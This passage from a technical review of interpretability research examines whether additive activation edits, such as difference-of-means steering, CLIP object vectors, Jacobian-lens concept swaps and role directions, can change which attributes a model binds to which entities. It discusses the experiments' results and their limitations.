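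To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. The correct answer was no for all 200 test prompts. They then made a subtract-and-add edit at the word "cool", meant to make the model treat Alice as uncool and therefore as having the opposite trait to Bob.

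The vectors came from 1,000 other lists with random traits. Let v_prior(tall) be the mean activation at a character's trait word when the previous character is tall. The edit adds

0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

at every layer. This is the usual difference of means, but sorting the texts by the previous character's trait makes the vector role-specific, because the current character's own trait averages out.

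The researchers compared adding it to the input to the MLPs at "cool" with adding it to that token's keys and values, the vectors attention uses to find a token and copy information from it. They edited the keys and values only after the model had processed the later characters, so this version measured what the model takes directly from Bob's token when it answers.

Adding the edit to the MLPs shifted the model towards reporting a conflict, and reversing the edit's sign shifted it away. Editing the keys and values did not induce reports of a conflict. Apparently, the MLPs at Bob's token compare his trait with Alice's as the model reads the list, and the answer draws on the result, so an edit made after the comparison is too late to affect it.

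Patching couldn't have tested this, because an activation taken from a text in which Alice is uncool would contain both her trait and the conflict the model had already computed. An additive edit can supply the trait alone.

When the researchers edited Alice's own trait word with current-entity vectors, both signs pushed the answer towards "yes", which suggests that the edit just disrupted the model. The prior-entity edit doesn't have this problem, but its result could have another explanation. The model might report a conflict whenever "cool" and "uncool" are both present in one activation, regardless of slot. Adding the current-entity vector for "uncool" at Bob's token would help to rule this out, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

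The factor of 0.1 was necessary because stronger edits disrupted the model's output. In informal checks where the model could reason before answering, stronger steering made it report Bob's trait as "unknown". The edit targeted Alice's record but had apparently destroyed Bob's, even though the two slots use nearly unrelated directions. Because the edit acts at every layer, even a tenth of the difference is a substantial change.

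### Which record answers a direct question

The model did not use the copy on Bob's tokens to name the tall character, just as it had not used it to answer whether anyone in the list was tall. Bogdan and Lindsey had the model complete "The tall character is named" and patched in activations from a text in which Alice and Carol had exchanged traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's tokens moved the answer from Alice towards Carol. Patching the tokens of Bob and David, who immediately followed Alice and Carol respectively, had no effect, although those tokens held the prior-entity records of the same traits.

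The copy does matter in the test of who came after Alice. Here the second text swapped Alice and Carol, and patching Bob's and David's tokens moved the answer from Bob towards David. Replacing the keys had more effect than replacing the values. This is consistent with attention locating the token marked "the previous entity is Alice" and then retrieving the name there.

Steering with prior-entity vectors has the same limitation as patching. When asked to recite the whole list, the model still gave the original traits. After the conflict edit, it could therefore report that two neighbours have opposite traits and then list traits that don't conflict. If the goal is to change Alice's trait, the edit fails the first condition for control, since the model still gives the old answer about her. A probe on the prior-entity slot would probably indicate success anyway, because it reads the directions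 that the edit changed.

An edit can also target the right place but the wrong layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied what a model infers about the expertise of its conversation partner. A probe detected this most accurately at layer 8, where changing it had no effect on the output. Adding the same activation difference past the model's midpoint recovered most of the effect, and its influence began near layer 36. The study covers only one model and 28 base conversations, but its result is consistent with Billa's finding that probe accuracy poorly predicts where steering works.

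Models may even fail to use a record they need. In binding tests in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS-20b found the correct binding in 73% of cases where the model gave a wrong answer.

### Two bindings on one token

In ordinary lists, the model loses little by ignoring the prior-entity slot, because each character's own tokens have the answer. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore wrote sentences that put pressure on the model to store two bindings in one place:

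*Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.*

The model then has to complete "Bob is the one who prepares" with "drinks". When the model reads "Alice prepares", the object hasn't appeared yet, and attention can't carry it backwards. The token "food" is the first that can link Alice to preparing food, and it also has to link Bob to consuming food. A bag of the four concepts Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes isn't enough, because the token "drinks" would have the same bag.

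There were 100 such texts with four questions each. Guessing between the two objects gives 50% accuracy. A model that stores only one of the two bindings at each object, and guesses when asked about the other, would score 75%, so a score of 75% or lower isn't evidence that the model can hold both.

Qwen3-32B was barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. The newest closed models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most consistently correct.

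Two controls kept the facts but changed the wording. With four separate sentences ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were almost perfect. They also did much better than on the original sentences when the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"). In that wording the two people still share an object, but the model can store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". The difficulty therefore seems to come from having to store both bindings at one token, although the original construction is also rarer in ordinary writing, which may explain some of the errors.

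How the successful models keep track of who does what is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The model might have a single vector for "Alice prepares", which an experimenter could subtract at "food" and add at "drinks". It might put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another, in which case the edit would need a different vector for each slot. Or it might avoid holding both bindings in one vector by storing one at "food" and the other at the following full stop, and the experimenter would have to find the right token to edit. The models in the test had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning could restate the text as four simple sentences and store each binding separately.

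### Scenes as sums of objects

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their whole input into one vector (an embedding), so the traits of all the entities in the input have to share it. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP is known as a bag of concepts, and *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed this for matching images with captions. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped 50–56% of the time, depending on the dataset. Yet linear probes identified a given object's attribute with at least 95% accuracy from the image embeddings and at least 99% from the text embeddings. Both embeddings therefore encode which attribute belongs to which object, but CLIP makes almost no use of this when it compares an image with a caption.

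Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found a simple structure behind the success of the probes. The embedding of a scene with two objects is approximately a sum:

scene ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

Each object's u was estimated as the average embedding of all scenes that contain it. Sums of these estimates explained 90% of the variation in CLIP's text embeddings and 75–78% in its image embeddings.

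If scenes are sums of objects, a subtract-and-add edit should be able to replace one:

scene ← scene − u(red cube) + u(green cube)

The two cubes differ only in colour, so this changes one attribute of one object, but it does so with vectors for whole objects. To score the edits, the researchers trained linear probes to recognise objects and checked whether they found the intended ones. In a retrieval test, they also checked whether the closest unedited embedding belonged to the intended scene. The table separates scenes whose two objects have nothing in common from scenes in which they share a colour or a shape. (DINOv2 is an image model trained without captions.)

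| Embeddings | Nothing shared: probe | Nothing shared: retrieval | Shared: probe | Shared: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CLIP, 3D shapes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, flat shapes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| DINOv2, 3D shapes | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The edits work very well when the objects have nothing in common, but retrieval often fails in a scene with a red cube and a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the objects interfere because both contribute along the same directions. This could happen if two red objects add less than twice as much "red" as one. Subtracting the full vector for "red cube" would then leave too little red for the sphere. Weaker edits often worked better in these scenes, which fits that explanation.

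### Exchanging an object and exchanging an attribute

It would be more convenient to turn the red cube green with general vectors for "red" and "green". To see why this fails, split an object's vector into a part for its colour, a part for its shape and a remainder that belongs to the combination:

u(red cube) = p(red) + q(cube) + m(red cube)

The p and q parts alone form a bag of concepts. Only m can record that the red thing is the cube. An experimenter who averages over all scenes with something green, and subtracts the average over all scenes with something red, gets approximately p(green) − p(red), because the remainders for different shapes average out. Adding this to a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere gives

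p(green) + q(cube) + m(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

Adding p(green) − p(red) puts the concept "green" in the scene, but the part that records the binding is still m(red cube). Exchanging whole objects also replaces m(red cube) with m(green cube), so the result is consistent. It also selects the right object, whereas in a scene with a red cube and a red sphere, p(green) − p(red) is the same vector whichever of them the experimenter wants to change.

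Uselis and colleagues removed concept vectors instead of exchanging them, but the result supports this account. After they subtracted all the concept vectors from CLIP's text embeddings, newly trained probes' accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for individual concepts but only to 0.99 for whole objects. For images, concept accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.05 and object accuracy from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors reduced all of these accuracies to 0.05 or less, while subtracting vectors for randomly chosen other concepts or objects had little effect. An edit can therefore remove nearly all the information about "red" that a linear probe can detect while leaving "red cube" detectable.

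The remainder is also small. Concepts alone explain 84% of the variation in the text embeddings, and the best object vectors explain 92%. An experimenter who judged a code by how much variation it explains might dismiss m as noise, even though m carries the binding.

None of this would be a serious obstacle if m followed a rule, as in a tensor product code, because the experimenter could then build a green cube from other green things and other cubes. To look for such a rule in CLIP, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Probes on the predicted image embeddings identified the concepts with 97% accuracy but the objects with only 17%. For text, the figures were 100% and 21%. A formula built from products of concept vectors recovered almost no objects either. CLIP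 seems to have a separate, largely unpredictable vector for each combination, so inserting a green cube requires examples of green cubes.

Models that use one vector per scene can avoid this result. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these models recognised new combinations almost perfectly when they had seen enough others in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training grew from 30% to 40%. The product formula fitted these models well, and across about 500 of them, those it fitted better also generalised better. An attribute edit built from reusable parts might work on such models, though the researchers didn't try one.

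The sum of objects may also fail in crowded scenes. In 3D scenes, it explained about 80% of the variation between CLIP's embeddings with two objects and 72% with three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested DINOv2-Large on images with 18 coloured shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes are in an image still leaves uncertainty about how they are combined. A linear probe on the model's summary vector removed 0.8% of that uncertainty. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, removed 37.9%, and a deep network removed 42.4%. If the summary were an exact sum of linearly independent object vectors, the linear probe should have done far better.

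Quadratic information is awkward for additive edits. If a readout has the form hᵀWh, adding v changes it by

hᵀ(W + Wᵀ)v + vᵀWv

The first term depends on h, so the same vector can strengthen a binding in one scene and weaken it in another. The editor would have to compute a new vector for each scene, as with the swap in a tensor product. Huang and colleagues looked beyond the summary vector, using a probe that could attend to the separate tokens for the parts of the image. This probe removed 94.1% of the uncertainty, and when an object was present, the probe's attention almost always peaked at that object's location.

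## Exchanging one concept for another with the Jacobian lens

Most of the edits described so far used vectors derived from examples, such as texts about Paris and texts about Rome. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead derive a vector for each word from how the model's layers respond to small changes. They then exchange two concepts by an amount that depends on how active each one is. The work comes from Anthropic, and most of the experiments used the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

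### Directions computed from possible future words

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the activation at one token in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and at later ones. If it is small enough, its effect is approximately a matrix multiplied by the change. This matrix of derivatives is a Jacobian. It differs from text to text, because it partly reflects what the model is doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of an edited token i and an affected token j:

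J = average of ∂h_final(j) / ∂h(i), for j at or after i

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector w for that token. Multiplying w by the transpose of J gives the token's J-lens vector at the edited layer:

v_Paris = Jᵀ w_Paris

The dot product of an activation with v_Paris estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to say "Paris", now or later, on average over contexts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, sorts the whole vocabulary by this score to produce a readable list of words. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which is close to what Billa used to predict where steering works. The J-lens gives meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens, and swaps along its vectors changed the models' answers more often.

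A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to activations that combine at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. These components typically account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. The lens's lists of words make sense only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next token.

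### Swapping two coordinates

To exchange a source concept s for a target concept t, the experimenter first finds the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation:

h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r

The remainder r is perpendicular to both vectors. The amounts c_s and c_t are the coordinates. They differ from dot products when the vectors overlap: an activation that is exactly v_Paris has a coordinate of 0 for Rome, even if the two vectors point in similar directions. The edit exchanges the coordinates and leaves r alone:

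h′ = c_t v_s + c_s v_t + r

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

h′ − h = (c_t − c_s)(v_s − v_t) = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

This is a subtract-and-add edit with strength c_s − c_t. If the coordinates are 3 for Paris and 0.5 for Rome, the edit subtracts 2.5 v_Paris and adds 2.5 v_Rome, leaving 0.5 for Paris and 3 for Rome. If the two coordinates are equal, the edit is zero. If Rome's is larger, the edit strengthens Paris and weakens Rome.

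Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the swap as removing one pattern and adding an equally strong one. That description is exact only when the target's coordinate starts at zero. Otherwise, the swap also sets the source's coordinate to the target's original value.

The strength is a linear function of h, so the swap is a gated edit like those of Gurgurov and colleagues, except that a formula sets the gate instead of training. A second swap undoes the first, as with the matrix that exchanges two roles in a tensor product. This is presumably why Gurnee and colleagues clamp the swapped coordinates when they edit a band of layers. When v_s and v_t have equal lengths, the swap is a reflection and preserves the activation's length, so normalisation doesn't weaken other features as it does after a large addition.

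Some experiments double the strength of the swap. This changes coordinates of 1 and 0 to −1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, so the edit overshoots in both directions and no longer preserves length.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose that in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", the activation at each city's token has a coordinate of 1 for that city and 0 for all others. Swapping the Paris and Rome coordinates at every token changes "Paris" to Rome and does nothing at "London", where both coordinates are zero. Adding a fixed vector at every token to turn Paris into Rome would leave Bob with two candidate cities, London and Rome. The swap avoids this without requiring the experimenter to specify which token is Alice's city.

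But the swap exchanges the two cities regardless of who lives in them. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and the experimenter swaps Paris and Rome at every token. If Bob also lives in Paris, both people move to Rome, and if he lives in Rome, he moves to Paris. The swap therefore can't move Alice to Rome while Bob stays there. To do that, the experimenter has to restrict the swap to Alice's token, so the choice of token determines whose city changes.

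Choosing a token doesn't help when one activation holds both pairs. Take the tensor product

T = Paris ⊗ a + London ⊗ b

with orthonormal cities and roles, and suppose that the J-lens vector for each city is the same in both roles, so that v_Paris = Paris ⊗ (a + b). The coordinates for Paris and London are then both ½. Swapping them changes nothing, although T does record who lives where. Swapping Paris and Rome, with coordinates ½ and 0, adds

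½ (Rome − Paris) ⊗ (a + b)

which is exactly the role-averaged vector that the difference of means produced, so it affects Bob as much as Alice.

Real J-lens vectors need not weight the roles equally. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each vector is a mixture of the model's response modes, which are directions in the activation that J maps to particular directions in the output. A mode's weight depends on how strongly J amplifies it and how well its output matches the token. If one mode represented "Paris as Alice's city" and another "Paris as Bob's city", v_Paris would combine them in fixed proportions. Each token has only one vector per layer, so an experimenter would have no separate vector for each role.

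Copies outside the J-space are a further problem. Bogdan and Lindsey found that models answer direct questions about a character from the current-entity record, not from the copy on the next character's tokens. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with information that a model holds inside or outside the J-space. If the parallel is literal, a swap could change the answer about Alice without changing the copy of her trait on Bob's tokens, but they didn't test this.

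### Redirecting reports and inferences

In the simplest experiment, Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all tokens made it answer "Rugby". Some effect is expected because the J-lens picks out directions by their influence on output words. To test whether other directions for the same concept work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues estimated concept vectors a different way, by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder.

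A harder test used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the new answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test, on a separate set of 90 prompts, again compared the two parts of a concept vector, using vectors estimated from texts that imply the intermediate concept.

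| What the swap exchanged | Reports: target in top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

All the edits in the report experiment had the same size, and the remainder comes from the same concept and contains most of the concept vector, so it is a stricter control than a random direction. The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect passes through the J-space, with later layers rederiving the concept from what the edit added.

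The spider result would be weaker evidence if v_spider contained some "8" and v_ant some "6". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly at various depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is consistent with the model working out the animal before the number of legs.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) considers a related explanation for questions about capitals. "France" and "Paris" might share a general "Frenchness", so that swapping countries changes the city directly, without a second step. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Othello study, thinks the difference in timing rules this out for Claude. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping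 the intermediate concept on some prompts.

### One swap for many questions

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. After exchanging "France" for "China", Gurnee and colleagues got "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language and "Asia" for the continent. Anthropic argues that at most one of these answers would have changed if the model stored the country separately for capitals, languages and continents. But each question was a separate prompt, and the swap covered every token across a band of layers, so it would have reached several copies if they used the same direction. The result shows that the model uses a shared direction for the country across these questions, but not that it reads the country from one place.

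Countries were also the most favourable of the four categories in the full experiment, which had four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months.

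Swaps tended to fail when the source concept was only weakly present before the edit, partly because the formula makes the edit small when c_s is small. In these cases the model usually kept its original answer and ranked the new one lower, and doubling the strength of the edit helped. For the number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its vectors for them may not line up with the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model has no usable direction for a concept.

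An arithmetic example comes closer to editing a role. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 instead greatly raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 thus depends on which intermediate result it replaces. However, the swap selects a step by its old value, so if two steps had both produced 21, one swap over all tokens and layers would have changed both. An experimenter might still separate them by depth, because the steps happen in different layers. When Gurnee and colleagues added difference-of-means vectors at a single layer, replacing 21 worked only around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), and replacing 42 worked around layer 79.

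### Answers change while the passage stays Spanish

The swap changes only some of the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped the concept of that language for another. With "Spanish" exchanged for "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Over eight passages, the swap changed essentially every answer that required naming the language or reasoning from it, but had almost no effect on continuing the text or detecting the inserted sentence.

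"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens readings for all of the tasks, so the edit had something to act on when Claude continued the text. However, Gurnee and colleagues describe applying the swap to the question's tokens, so the continuation may have drawn on the language of the passage's tokens, which the edit did not change.

A second experiment applied the swap everywhere, but it has a different weakness. Claude read text with lines of a fixed width and either continued it, stated how many characters a line had, or gave the first letter of that number. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the stated number from "46" to "65" and the first letter from "F" to "S", but did not move the line breaks. However, number words were absent from the J-lens readings when the model was only continuing the text. Both coordinates were therefore near zero and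 the swap would have changed very little, so the unmoved line breaks are weak evidence. The absence of number words is more informative, because the model was evidently keeping count in some other form.

An edit might therefore make the model answer "Rome" when asked where Alice lives, but still write that she walks home along the Seine when it continues a story about her. The edit would pass a test made up only of such questions.

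None of these experiments tests whether an edit can select between entities. The spider prompt mentions only one animal and the France prompts only one country, so there is no second entity whose answer the edit could wrongly change. Most of the swaps also act at every token. The results show that a J-lens swap can replace a concept and that later steps use the replacement, which is needed for the first condition for control, but they don't test the second condition.

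### One vector per word

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the gap under the heading "Beyond a bag of concepts". A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how they are bound together. They think it plausible that the model gives its concepts roles or combines them into relations in ways the J-lens can't detect. The J-space would then be a first approximation to what the model reasons with.

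How often this matters depends on how many concepts share the J-space at one token. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the paper, thought 25 active concepts was a high number compared with the three or four items of human working memory, and suspected that many of the 25 were facets of the same thing. Partly in response to their questions, Gurnee and colleagues added experiments. At any given comma in a list of unrelated words, they could detect only about six of the words the model had already read, and only one or two in a single layer.

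That is mildly encouraging for editing, since two unrelated attributes will often not be active in the same J-space at once. But cities are related, and when all the words in a list belonged to one category, nearly the entire category became active within the first few items, including words that had not yet appeared. If "Paris" and "London" in a text also activate "Rome", the difference c_s − c_t shrinks and so does the edit. In another added experiment, the model could represent two unrelated concepts at the same token when instructed to. A J-lens reading of such a token would show both concepts but not which one belongs to whom.

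Nanda regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to a real working memory, and expects the noise to harm edits more than readings. Removing a concept along an imprecise direction takes away only part of it, and strengthening the edit to remove the rest also amplifies the effect of the direction's error. The double-strength swap that rescued 25 more trials therefore probably carries a greater risk of spillover, which the experiments didn't measure.

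Some concepts have no J-lens vector because their names take more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues built substitutes from the average activation just before the model would output a given word, corrected for how activations normally vary. Exchanging these vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Exchanging the vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not have this effect. The substitutes extend the method to more names, but each name still has only one vector, whatever role it plays.

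Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise the objection most relevant to roles. In their part of the commentary, they distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the set of representations that the model would actually use as its workspace. The J-lens has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which mean the same thing. The W-space might instead have one representation for a dog, another for a sheepdog, and others for a dog as the agent or the patient of an action. If so, the J-lens vector for "dog" may blend several of these, and swapping it for "cat" in "The dog chased the dog" could not change only the dog doing the chasing. An experimenter would need a separate direction for the role, which Dawlah and colleagues looked for in the J-space.

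## Does pushing along a role direction change who did what?

"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" mention the same people and the same action, so a list of active concepts would be the same for both. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space also encodes who acts (the agent) and whom the action affects (the patient), and whether pushing an activation along a role direction changes how the model represents who did what. They conclude that the J-space carries little information about roles, and that the push changes the model's answers but not its representation of who did what. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but the second rests on a score that a uniform push could hardly raise even if it did change the roles.

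### Separating role from word order

The test sentences come in families of four, which put one target person in each role and in each position. In one example, the target is the doctor. After each sentence, the model reads "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The", and the measure is the log-odds log(P(doctor)/P(lawyer)) for the next word. It is positive if the model gives "doctor" a higher probability than "lawyer".

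| Doctor's role | Sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| Agent | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| Patient | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The model names the right agent every time, but with much less confidence when the doctor is the patient. Averaging over the two positions gives 8.56 for the agent sentences and −1.69 for the patient sentences, a gap of 10.25. Without the averaging, a word-order effect could look like a role effect, because agents usually come first in English.

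In their main experiments, Dawlah and colleagues used three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. Each pair appeared in plain active and passive sentences, clefts ("It was the doctor who ..."), relative clauses, and sentences about giving something to someone. That made 600 families, or 2,400 sentences, for each of three models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. In these experiments, they read and edited activations at a single layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, either at the target's token or at the end of the sentence.

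### Reading the role from an activation

A linear probe had to say whether the target was the agent or the patient. It read either the full activation, its J-space component (built from up to 16 J-lens vectors), the remainder after removing that component, or the activation's projection onto 16 random directions. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, where guessing gives 0.50:

| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
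|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space component barely lowers the probe's performance, so most of the readable information about roles must lie outside it. A quadratic probe, which could in principle detect a product of role and filler, did no better on the J-space. At the target's token, it scored 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B.

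The small deficit relative to random directions is less informative. A linear probe can more easily exploit a fixed set of directions, and the random projection keeps the same 16 for every sentence, while the J-space component uses whichever J-lens vectors fit that sentence best. The most active J-lens vectors also mixed tokenizer noise with grammatical terms such as "noun" and "Passive", so the J-space reading at this layer may not have captured the sentence's concepts well, even as an unordered set.

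A more serious problem is that the probes in the table trained and were tested on the same pairs of people. When the researchers trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was 0.283 from the full activation and 0.320 from the J-space. That is well below chance, so the probe had learned something that reversed in the new pair. They put this down to the probing setup and treat the same-pair results as primary. But it means that an accuracy of 0.98 doesn't establish a general direction for "agent" at the full stop. The probe may have learned something closer to "the doctor did it". (Their checks with other random directions and other layers of Gemma-3-12B gave accuracies of about 0.32, so these seem to come from the probes that fell below chance.)

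Probes at the target's own token did transfer to a new pair, but weakly, with accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644 from the full activation and 0.510 to 0.524 from the J-space. On Qwen, accuracy from the 16 random directions reached 0.713, well above accuracy from the full activation, which contains them. Three pairs are probably too few to measure transfer reliably.

### Two ways to fit a role direction

The first method is the usual difference of means, agent minus patient. This direction was unstable at the end of the sentence. Refitting it on resampled sentences gave vectors whose average cosine similarity with the original was 0.580 to 0.679, below the 0.8 the researchers had required in advance. Pushing along it also didn't change the answers.

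The second method uses gradients, and all the binding scores below come from it:

r = average of ∇(z_target − z_other), rescaled to length 1

Here z is the logit of each person's name after the role question, and the gradient is taken with respect to the activation. Dawlah and colleagues adapted the method from *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2024), which modelled the relation between a subject and an object as a linear map and inverted the map to find concept directions. The gradient directions were very stable, with similarities of 0.967 to 0.999.

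However, it is doubtful that r is a role direction, because the average pools sentences in which the doctor is the agent with sentences in which the doctor is the patient, so it does not contrast the roles. To a first approximation, r is the direction in which a small push most increases the model's preference for answering "doctor". It is therefore similar to the J-lens difference v_doctor − v_lawyer, but computed from role questions instead of general text. Pushing along r should change the answer almost by construction. The study also describes its directions as lying inside the J-space, but the formula does not confine r to that space.

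### The binding score

The edit is h ← h + scr, where c is the strength and s is +1 to push the target towards the agent role and −1 to push it towards the patient role. The vector is the same whichever role the target has in the sentence.

Suppose that the push only makes the model readier to say "doctor". The log-odds then rise by the same amount in agent and patient sentences, and the gap between them stays at 10.25. A push that changed the binding should instead have an effect that depends on the role. Pushing the doctor towards agent should do little where the doctor is already the agent and a lot where the doctor is the patient. If G(s) is the gap under a push and G(0) the gap without one, the binding score is

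score = G(0) − (G(+1) + G(−1))/2

The first row here uses the worked example, and the others are made up to illustrate the two cases.

| Case | Doctor is agent | Doctor is patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 |
| Changed report, towards agent | 9.56 | −0.69 | 10.25 |
| Changed report, towards patient | 7.56 | −2.69 | 10.25 |
| Changed binding, towards agent | 8.56 | 1.31 | 7.25 |
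| Changed binding, towards patient | 5.56 | −1.69 | 7.25 |

The score is 0 for the changed report and 3 for the changed binding.

A score counted as positive only if it also exceeded the scores from three controls of matched strength: a random direction, the direction fitted for someone not in the sentence (such as a chef), and the gradient direction recomputed with randomly flipped signs.

### Answers moved, but the score did not

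On Gemma-3-12B, the push towards agent moved the log-odds by +0.94 and the push towards patient moved them by −0.99. A random direction of the same strength moved them by −0.01. So the direction does control the answer, in both directions. The binding scores were no better than those of the absent person's direction:

| Model | Strength c | Binding score | Score with absent person's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
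| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | −0.0006 | −0.0046 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 256 | −0.0140 | −0.0308 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 64 | −0.0134 | −0.0161 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 128 | −0.0568 | −0.0561 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 256 | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

The Qwen row is weak evidence either way, because the push didn't steer that model's answers as intended. The push clearly did steer the two Gemma models' answers, and Dawlah and colleagues infer that it changed their answers about roles without changing which entity is bound to which role.

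But the shifts were small. A shift of 0.94 wouldn't have changed the preferred answer in any of the four doctor sentences, though it would have come very close in one.

### Could a uniform push raise the score?

Let A(x) be the log-odds in the agent sentences after a push of signed size x, and P(x) the log-odds in the patient sentences. Written out, the score is

[A(0) − P(0)] − ½[A(c) + A(−c) − P(c) − P(−c)]

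If both respond linearly, so that A(x) = A(0) + ax and P(x) = P(0) + bx, then the two signs cancel and the score is exactly zero. This holds even if a and b are different. What remains for small pushes comes from curvature:

score ≈ ½c²(P″ − A″)

where P″ and A″ are the second derivatives at zero. The score is positive only if the log-odds level off as the push takes each sentence further into the role the doctor already has.

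In an ideal tensor product, an edit can change who did what and still have a binding score of zero. Suppose the roles and fillers are orthonormal, and the log-odds are the dot product of doctor − lawyer with whatever occupies the agent role. When the lawyer is the agent, adding (doctor − lawyer) ⊗ agent puts the doctor in the agent role exactly, and the log-odds go from −1 to 1. When the doctor is already the agent, the same edit leaves 2 doctor − lawyer there, and the log-odds go from 1 to 3. The binding score is zero because the gap between the two sentences is 2 before the edit and stays at 2 after a push in either direction.

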